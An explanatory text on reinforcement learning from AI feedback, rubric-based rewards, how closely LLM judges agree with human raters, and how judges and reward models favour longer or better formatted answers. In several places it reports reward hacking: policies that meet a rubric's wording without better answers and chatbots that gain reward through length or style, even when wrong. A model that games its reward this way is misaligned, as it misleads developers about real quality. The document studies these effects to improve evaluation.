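In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge's verdicts replace some or all of the human comparisons used in RLHF. Anthropic introduced a version called Constitutional AI in December 2022. A language model compared two responses according to a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became training labels for a reward model, which was also trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. Anthropic then used the reward model to train the chatbot, as in RLHF.

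In 2023, researchers at Google trained one summarisation model with AI labels and another with human labels. People preferred the first model's summaries to those from the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a win rate from an LLM judge because people made the final comparison, but it may not carry over to chatbots, whose answers vary more than summaries.

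The Google researchers also tried removing the reward model. The judge scored each new response from 1 to 10, and the probability-weighted average, calculated much as in G-Eval, served as the reward. This avoids relying on a reward model trained on earlier responses, which can become outdated as the policy changes. But the judge has to score every response produced during training.

Rubric-based rewards give the judge a separate list of criteria for each prompt. They are useful for questions in fields such as medicine, where a program can't check the answer but an expert can say what it should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Scale AI, used language models to write the criteria with the help of reference answers. The reward was either the weighted share of criteria that a response met or a single score from a judge given the whole rubric.

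Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and their rubric scores are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.6, so training makes the second and fourth responses more likely and the other two less likely. A criterion that all four meet therefore has no effect on which ones training favours.

The Scale AI researchers found that rubric rewards improved a small model's HealthBench score more than rewards from a judge that gave a 1-to-10 score without a rubric. HealthBench also uses an LLM to check written criteria, so the result doesn't show that people would notice the same improvement. A model trained this way may also learn to meet the wording of a criterion without giving a better answer.

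A training run with 500 steps, 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt produces 256,000 responses. At Commey's rough prices, judging each response once would cost about $2,600 to $12,800 with a language model, compared with at least $256,000 with human raters. Checking ten criteria separately for each response would take 2.56 million judgements, so a single score based on the whole rubric is attractive even though it makes the reward harder to inspect.

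## How often language-model judges agree with people

The claim that an LLM judge can stand in for people goes back to Zheng and colleagues. They reported in 2023 that when GPT-4 and a human voter both named a winner, they agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. Agreement is lower when ties are included, and it varies widely with the task, the judge and the people.

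### The study behind the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Another 58 judges were people, who each judged pairs for at least 20 questions. The table shows how often GPT-4 or a second person gave the same first-turn verdict as a randomly chosen person.

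| Compared with one person | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 choosing between two answers | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| GPT-4 scoring each answer separately | 60% of 1,280 | 85% of 739 |
| Another person | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

Leaving out ties removes 36% of the comparisons in the first row, including those where GPT-4 contradicted itself. The 85% agreement rate therefore applies to the clearer cases.

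Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time when ties were excluded, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. But Claude and the visitor both named a winner in only 48% of the comparisons, compared with 63% for GPT-4. With ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 53% to 54% for the other two.

Any judge that sides with the majority can beat the 81% agreement between people, so GPT-4's 85% doesn't show that it was a better judge than a person. A fairer benchmark is how often one person agrees with the majority, which was 90% without ties and 81% with them. Those figures are slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4 was about 5 points below this benchmark without ties and 15 points below it with them.

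Agreement also depends on which chatbots the study compares. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for those of very different quality. Many comparisons between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B are easy to judge, but a developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

When someone disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included things they had missed, but the figures could also partly reflect how persuasive GPT-4's writing is, since it had produced convincing explanations for opposite verdicts on the answers about Japanese etiquette.

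### Why 85% agreement can come with a kappa of 0.51

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 LLM judges from nine companies on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, for a total of about 541,000 judgements including repeated runs. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the comparisons that people had not called a tie, so the best judges did no better than GPT-4 in 2023. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much lower, from 0.38 to 0.51. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, with 84.9% agreement.

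Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 points to chance agreement. But if people and the judge each picked the two answers equally often, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of

(0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

Chance therefore explains about 15 of the 34 points. Allowing ties as a third verdict doesn't explain the rest, because with three equally common verdicts chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. RewardBench's pairs have no ties, so it provides a check. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the pairs right, which should give a kappa of 0.88, and Norman and colleagues report 0.879.

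The remaining difference on MT-Bench probably comes from ties, which seem to be excluded from the agreement figure but not from kappa. If people called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, while the judge always picked a winner, GPT-4.1's 83.0% agreement with people on untied comparisons would become 0.83 × 0.8 = 66% agreement on all of them. Expected agreement by chance would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so kappa would be (0.66 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.44, close to the reported 0.45. The one-fifth share is an assumption, but Zheng and colleagues also found 66% agreement for GPT-4 with ties included.

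The 84.9% is how often the judge picks the right winner when people see one, while kappa also falls when the judge names a winner but people see no difference. A developer who only wants to rank models can mostly ignore those errors, provided the judge doesn't consistently favour one model when it makes them. They matter more to someone who relies on the judge to tell when two answers are about equally good.

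A kappa of 0.51 also looks better when compared with agreement between people. People agree with each other on 63% of comparisons, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42 if they call a fifth of comparisons a tie. On MT-Bench, then, the judges of 2026 agree with people roughly as well as people agree with each other, and disagreement between people keeps every kappa low.

### Judging which answer is correct

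Each pair in JudgeBench contains one correct and one incorrect response to a difficult question about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. In 2024, *JudgeBench* reported 56.6% accuracy for GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

By 2026, Norman and colleagues found accuracies from 64.5% to 96.4%. The table shows kappa for seven of their judges.

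| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The contrast is clearest in the three OpenAI models, where kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 but hardly changed on MT-Bench. A model that solves harder problems can recognise more wrong answers, but it still can't agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. However, JudgeBench has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of its questions in training. On the other hand, Norman and colleagues may have lowered the scores of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by switching off or limiting their built-in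 reasoning.

Judges' rankings also varied between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Calculated from the published ranks, the Spearman correlation is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of them. RewardBench's labels mostly reflect known flaws in the rejected response, so it makes sense that its ranking is similar to JudgeBench's.

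Some of this reshuffling is noise. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error of an MT-Bench kappa is about 0.015, and probably more because many comparisons share a question. The fifth and fifteenth judges are only 0.03 apart, so Llama's fifth place on MT-Bench means little, but its JudgeBench result is far too weak to be due to chance. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on both preference and correctness, because a judge that catches wrong answers may still not share people's preferences.

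### Grading against a reference answer

Judges agree with people most when they have a reference answer and only need to check whether a response matches it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers to questions about documents such as technical manuals and company reports. Three experts also graded each answer against the reference as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.80.

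The researchers first required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the experts' average, and 36 models passed. Because a judge can pass this test while always grading too harshly, they then compared the judge's kappa with the experts' own. A judge passed this second test if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average, and 27 models passed.

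This cut-off is less meaningful than it sounds because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Qwen3-4B failed with 0.749. GPT-4o also failed, but its kappa of 0.728 still counts as substantial agreement on the usual scale for describing kappa.

Four models agreed with the experts unusually well, with Mixtral 8x22B reaching the highest kappa, 0.813. Han and colleagues suggest that such models might be more reliable than individual experts or might miss nuances over which experts reasonably disagree. But 0.813 is only slightly above the experts' kappa of 0.80, and a judge that usually sides with the majority, like GPT-4 in the 2023 study, would produce that difference anyway.

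Mixtral 8x22B was the best of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* but had the lowest JudgeBench kappa of the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that judges in *Judge's Verdict* can compare each response with a reference answer, while on JudgeBench they have to work out which response is correct. Zheng and colleagues' small maths test supports this explanation, since a reference answer prevented most of GPT-4's mistakes. But the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and Mixtral had written some of the answers in *Judge's Verdict*, which may have helped it.

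### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret if its verdicts change between runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models on MT-Bench three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings.

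| Judge | Alpha with itself | Alpha with people | Matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.43 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.51 | 0.39 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.24 | 56% |

Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61% of comparisons. The alpha between people was 0.48, not far above Qwen's 0.43. People matched the majority 83% of the time, but this figure probably overstates their agreement because each person's vote helps decide the majority.

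Norman and colleagues found far more stable judges than Haldar and Hockenmaier did. On MT-Bench, the average alpha between repeated runs was 0.94 for the 17 judges they tested this way, and Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the least stable judge in the table, reached 0.95. The difference is probably due to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Norman and colleagues set it to zero, so the model nearly always picked the most probable token, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges sampled tokens.

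Turning off sampling makes a judge's verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary contradicts its source article. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent summaries equal weight.

| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |
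| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling lowers accuracy, but the drops are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking the majority vote of three runs helped a little more, but took three times the computation.

A judge can also be highly repeatable and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' study, with an alpha of 0.99 on MT-Bench, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29 and it often favoured a response because of its position. When Zheng and colleagues added example judgements to GPT-4's prompt, its verdicts became more consistent but did not agree noticeably better with people.

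### Agreement depends on the criterion and the people

Overall agreement can hide large differences between criteria. Haldar and Hockenmaier also used SummEval, a set of 1,700 summaries that experts and crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5. The highest alpha between an LLM judge and the experts was 0.73, for factual consistency with the article. Alpha for fluency was much lower and sometimes negative, which means that the judge and the experts agreed less than expected by chance.

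The experts agreed with each other much more on factual consistency (alpha of 0.80) than on relevance (0.40). Alpha between experts and crowd workers was at most 0.25 on every criterion. A judge therefore can't agree well with both groups, so a developer has to decide whose ratings it should reproduce.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 LLM judges with people on 20 language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the study found that agreement varied widely by model, by the quality being assessed and by type of data. It recommended checking a judge against human labels for each new use, a lesson that also follows from SummEval.

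### Clinicians in Rwanda

Expert work that depends on local knowledge is a harder test, because the judge may lack that knowledge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 questions from Rwandan community health workers. Five chatbots and local clinicians answered the questions, and six other Rwandan clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

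Two clinicians rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The researchers dropped 18 cases in which the clinicians still disagreed. They gave five LLM judges the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Main tendency |
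|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed |

The test requires both a small difference and strong evidence that the difference is small. But it compares average scores, so a judge could pass while giving individual answers the wrong scores. On individual answers, the weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, and was only 0.32 between clinicians, even after their discussions. Kappa can be low when most answers get similar scores. It was much higher between LLM judges, at 0.53, so agreement among several judges is weak evidence that clinicians would agree with them.

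No judge matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The clinicians saw some potential for bias in the answers, but nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. Developers therefore can't use those judges' scores to tell which answers are biased.

Combining the judges helped only slightly. A simple average of all five judges matched the clinicians on one criterion. A weighted panel of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched them on five, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the same human ratings they used to test the panel, so it might do worse on new answers.

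When the judges rated answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English, average error grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but fell by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. The Kinyarwanda sample included only 108 of the 524 questions, so these differences are less certain than the English results.

Language-model judges are attractive because they are much cheaper than clinicians. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, while a clinician cost $9.17, about 75 times as much. Williams and colleagues used a fairly simple prompt and suggest that local clinical guidelines or better examples might close some of the gap. They also point out that a judge that disagrees with clinicians could sometimes be right, but their study has no independent standard of correctness to test this.

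Williams and colleagues contrast their 1-to-5 ratings with HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, which may be easier to judge. Language-model judges can work well on other narrow medical tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), a judge closely reproduced physicians' classifications of chatbot responses to patients' questions about medical procedures, but the paper recommends using it to assist physicians, not replace them.

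### Ranking models and choosing what to delegate

A judge's errors on single answers partly cancel out when its verdicts are averaged to rank models. Zheng and colleagues found that average win rates under LLM judges closely followed those under people, both on MT-Bench and on Arena votes. *Replacing Judges with Juries* also used Arena's votes as the standard for comparing judges.

Arena-Hard's rank correlations with Arena were 0.93 to 0.97, while the median in Han and Kim's later test was 0.67. The gap is smaller than it seems because Li and colleagues used Spearman's rho, whereas Han and Kim used Kendall's tau, which is usually lower. In typical data, a rho of 0.93 corresponds to a tau of about 0.77. Han and Kim's best judge, at 0.89, therefore did at least as well as the judges on Arena-Hard, but their worst, at 0.17, was hardly usable, so one judge's correlation is a poor guide to another's.

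When two chatbots are close in quality, a developer can make up for a judge's random errors by collecting more verdicts. Suppose people prefer a new version of a chatbot 55% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 70% of comparisons, as GPT-4 did for chatbots of similar quality. The judge would then prefer the new version 52% of the time (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3). To put the result two standard errors above 50%, the developer would need about 2,500 verdicts from the judge, compared with 400 from people. At Commey's prices, the judge's verdicts would still cost less, at $25 to $125 compared with more than $400 for people's.

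Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if the judge's errors favour one version. LLM judges are therefore most useful for ranking models that are clearly different and for checking answers against a reference. They are riskier for choosing between near-equal versions, especially if one has a new style that the developer hasn't tested with people.

A fixed pass mark is also risky because some judges score more harshly than others. In the Rwandan study, GPT-5 usually gave lower scores than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave higher ones, so a chatbot that had to average 4 out of 5 might fail with GPT-5 and pass with Gemini. Both judges could still rank a set of chatbots correctly. Williams and colleagues suggest that panels might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models, but they advise against phasing out human experts.

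## Preference for longer and better formatted answers

Choosing the longer of two chatbot answers matches human preferences more often than chance, even though this rule needs no training, reference answer or second model. Reward models and LLM judges often learn a similar rule, along with a preference for lists, headings and bold text. Developers therefore have to work out how much of a high score comes from an answer's content and how much from its presentation.

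### Length as a metric

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer of two responses was the preferred one in three datasets. In WebGPT, annotators chose between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both a helpful and a deliberately unhelpful reply to each conversation, so nobody chose between them. The researchers also trained a reward model on each dataset. The last column shows the average correlation between reward and length across eight responses to the same prompt.

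| Dataset | Accuracy of "choose the longer" | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The rule is a weak proxy, but on WebGPT a trained reward model beat it by only 6 points.

Some of the preference for length is justified. Someone who asks how to change a tyre needs all the steps, and an answer that leaves out two of them is shorter and worse. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik gave five LLM judges pairs of responses, one complete and one cut short. The judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

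Length is a much worse criterion for comparing whole chatbots than for comparing individual answers. If one chatbot writes the longer answer to 95 out of 100 prompts, the rule of picking the longer answer gives it a win rate of 95%, regardless of the answers' content. Its developer could raise that to 100% by instructing the chatbot to write more.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

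WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over the course of training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. In the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, annotators had mostly preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

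Length is easy to detect in any pair of answers, while accuracy and relevance have to be checked differently for each prompt. A reward model that can't learn much from most of its data will therefore rely on length more than the annotators did.

Removing the length imbalance from the data helped only sometimes. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the new reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, at 0.62. Another method added training pairs in which the rejected response answered a different prompt. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, presumably because length doesn't help to identify which response answers the prompt.

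### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots with PPO. To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, they grouped responses from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards within each group. Suppose short responses score 1 and long ones score 2, both before and after training. A chatbot that switches from short to long responses gains one point of reward, but the rewards within each group stay the same, so the whole gain comes from length.

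The table gives the share of the reward gain that length accounted for. It also shows how often the trained chatbot's responses beat the original's, and how often responses from a chatbot trained with length as its only reward did.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Gain due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
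| Stack | 203, 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The 98% estimate is uncertain because responses on WebGPT more than doubled in length and few groups contained responses from both before and after training. When a stronger KL penalty kept the chatbot closer to its starting point, length still accounted for about 85% of the gain. On Stack, the original responses were already near the maximum length, so the chatbot could gain less by writing more.

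The length-only reward was highest at a target number of tokens, L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

For WebGPT, the target length L was 156 tokens, so a response of 100 tokens received a reward of 0.64, one of 156 received 1 and one of 230 received 0.53. This formula does not measure quality, but the chatbots trained with it did about as well as those trained with a reward model. With only 500 test prompts, none of the differences is meaningful.

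A length bias in the evaluators could explain part of this result. They were simulated annotators that ran on OpenAI's models, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluators may favour longer responses. But training for length also changed something else. The researchers sampled eight responses from the original chatbot and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the length-trained chatbot's responses but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and other unnatural ways of filling space, so more descriptive writing became the easiest way to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the length-trained chatbot's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

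A longer answer isn't always the price of a better one. On Stack, the chatbot trained with the length-balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary PPO chatbot in 57% of comparisons. All these experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and no human evaluators, so the exact shares may not apply to current chatbots. The method does, since anyone with a reward model can sort responses by length and repeat the calculation. (SimPO's division by length deals with a related problem in scores computed from probabilities.)

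### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also rewarded length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer concisely or verbosely. Its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary answers, and its verbose answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt. It adds up three terms to get the log-odds of a win, which convert to a probability in the same way as a difference between two Bradley-Terry scores:

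log-odds of a win = model term + prompt term + length term

The model term is the same for every prompt and represents how good the tested model is compared with the opponent. The prompt term allows for the fact that some prompts suit one of the two models better. The length term is

c × tanh(d / s)

Here d is the length of the tested model's response minus that of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so a response that is ten times longer doesn't count for much more than one that is three times longer. The regression fits c to the judge's preferences, and a high c means the judge tended to prefer this model's answers when they were longer than the opponent's.

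To get the length-controlled win rate, the benchmark sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each prompt and averages the results. Suppose the regression gives a model term of −0.4 and c = 1, and there are three prompts. The tested model's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's on the first, equally long on the second and two standard deviations longer on the third.

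| Prompt | Model term | Prompt term | Length term | Probability of a win | Without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 66% | 48% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.96 | 57% | 33% |
| Average | | | | 54% | 40% |

The model appears slightly better than its opponent until the calculation removes the effect of length, and then it is clearly worse.

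With real data, the length correction narrowed the range of win rates for concise and verbose GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters favour longer answers too, and their votes were not corrected for length. Since correcting the judge's verdicts still brought them closer to those votes, the judge must have rewarded length more than people do, at least for the models on the leaderboard at the time.

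### Style control on Arena

In August 2024, Arena's developers applied the same idea to human votes. They added terms for style to the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The remaining terms cover headings and bold text. Each difference is relative, so a 300-token answer compared with a 200-token one has a length difference of (300 − 200) / (300 + 200) = 0.2. If the weight for length were 1, the longer answer would win 55% of votes between equally good models. The controlled ranking uses only the scores a and b.

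AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena uses one set of style weights for all models. Length had by far the largest of these weights. When Arena controlled for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the ranking, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, moved down.

Style therefore influences the human votes against which judges are tested. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rich formatting swayed human evaluators as well as language models. A judge that reproduced Arena's votes perfectly would also reproduce this preference, so a developer has to decide whether the judge should have it.

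### Does controlling for length remove quality?

One objection to these corrections is that length and quality often go together. Suppose a chatbot's answers are as long as its opponent's on half the prompts, where it wins 50% of the time. On the other half, it writes an extra paragraph and wins 70%. The regression attributes the 20-point difference to length and reports a controlled win rate of about 50%. This is fair if the extra paragraph is padding, but it penalises the chatbot for being more helpful if the paragraph contains a step or warning that people needed.

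More data can't settle which of these is true, because the votes would look the same in both cases. *VoirDire* (2026) makes this argument formally for panels of LLM judges. When several judges agree, their verdicts alone can't show whether they are responding to quality or to a surface feature they all favour. To find out, someone has to change the feature while keeping quality constant and see whether the scores change.

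Arena's developers accepted the point about their own method, noting that the analysis is observational and that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The usual reply is that a controlled ranking estimates only whose answers people would prefer if the style were the same. It still counts any advantage that doesn't vary with length. If a chatbot's answers are more accurate whether they are short or long, its model term includes that advantage.

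AlpacaEval's controlled win rates can also be checked against human votes, which they matched better than the raw win rates did. Arena's style control can't be checked this way because human votes are already the standard, so the choice between Arena's controlled and uncontrolled rankings depends on what the reader wants to know. A company choosing a chatbot that its customers will like might prefer the uncontrolled ranking. A company that needs correct answers to technical questions has more reason to use the controlled one, although extra length is also most likely to be useful for such questions.

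### RM-Bench

A benchmark can separate style from correctness by presenting each answer in several styles. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *RM-Bench* for 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct response and a similar one with an error. In one example, the correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics was added to the wrong response, its score rose to 4.66.

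Each response comes in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Style of the two responses | A model that sees only style | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-340B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
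| Easy | The correct one is more detailed or better formatted | 100% | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| Normal | Both have the same style | 50% | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Hard | The wrong one is more detailed or better formatted | 0% | 46.6% | 56.1% |

The third column shows the scores of a hypothetical model that always chose the fancier response. A model that ignored style would score the same at all three levels. Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but its score fell 42 points from the easy level to the hard level, where it was below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code. A developer who trained a chatbot with Skywork could have taught it to give longer answers even when they were wrong.

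The hard level is an extreme test because it compares concise correct responses with detailed wrong ones. On general-knowledge prompts, the correct responses average 40 tokens and the wrong ones over 400. Most of a wrong response may still be accurate, and some people would prefer it if they didn't notice the error. RM-Bench labels responses by correctness, so its results measure how easily style outweighs an error, not how often a reward model disagrees with people.

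The bias can also favour plainer answers. The chatbot SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons, where the correct response was the plainer one, and 57.5% on easy ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. The first was NVIDIA's Nemotron, which scores correctness and verbosity separately and so should keep length out of the correctness score. This worked for safety, where a refusal looks very different from a harmful answer, but in mathematics and code the correctness scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. The second was DPO's implicit reward. On four training datasets, DPO models scored 2 to 5 points higher on average than ordinary reward models trained on the same data. Without their reference models, they scored 3 to 10 points lower than the ordinary reward models.

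The 46.6% is no longer typical of leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a successor from 2025, averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, according to *Skill-RM*. Its hard accuracy must therefore be at least 78%, even if it got every easy and normal comparison right. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of the judges it compared, but not in the fourth, a Skywork model. However, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was highly susceptible to several of the 12 kinds of bias that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested by editing responses. Developers have known about RM-Bench since 2024, so some of the improvement may be specific to the kinds of style it tests.

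### Two conflicting results on length

Two studies from 2026 found conflicting evidence on whether LLM judges still favour longer responses. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. On MT-Bench, it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and 0.003 for GPT-4o. They concluded that validation should no longer emphasise length much under standard prompts for comparing two responses, but cautioned that they had tested only one such prompt.

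In November 2026, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University published a preprint that seems to show the reverse. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that GPT-4o changed its verdict in 36.6% of tests when an answer's length changed, and in 39.4% when an answer became a comprehensive list. The researchers had first looked for features that might explain 1,830 cases in which a model contradicted a unanimous human verdict. On average across judges, adding list formatting reversed 28.6% of verdicts, a focus on implementation 19.6% and a professional tone 15.4%. Technical jargon and a narrative structure each reversed about 8%.

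One of the two studies measured the correlation between response length and verdicts, using responses as chatbots wrote them. This correlation is near zero if the longer response wins about as often as the shorter one. The other study edited one response and counted how many verdicts changed.

A judge can favour length even when its scores show no correlation with length. Suppose it adds half a point for every extra 100 words, but the longer responses in a dataset are worse by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so longer responses win half the time. Padding a losing response with 100 words would still add half a point to its score, and it would then win every comparison it had lost by less than that. Conversely, an unbiased judge would produce a positive correlation if the longer responses were better.

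### Is a correlation near zero plausible?

If people favour longer answers, a judge that agrees with them should appear to favour longer answers too. Suppose people choose the longer response 59.6% of the time, the figure for Stack. Counting "longer" as 1 and "shorter" as −1, the correlation between length and their choices is 0.596 − 0.404 = 0.19. GPT-4o agreed with people on about 83% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties. If its errors had nothing to do with length, its own correlation with length would be

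0.19 × (0.83 − 0.17) = 0.13

With WebGPT's weaker preference of 55.7%, the correlation would be about 0.08. Using the difference in length instead of just its direction would change these figures somewhat, but GPT-4o's reported correlation is more than 20 times smaller than either figure.

A true value near zero would therefore be unusual. It could occur if people don't favour longer answers on MT-Bench, which is possible because its weaker chatbots may have rambled. It could also occur if all 21 judges lean against length just enough to cancel out the human preference, which is hard to believe of models from nine companies. The correlation for the human votes would settle the matter and require no new data, but Norman and colleagues don't report it.

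The values are also closer to zero than would normally happen by chance. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.02. Even if the true correlation were exactly zero, a single judge's result would be further from zero than 0.0103, the largest value in the study, about 60% of the time. The judges all saw the same responses, so their errors are related, but 21 results this small are still surprising.

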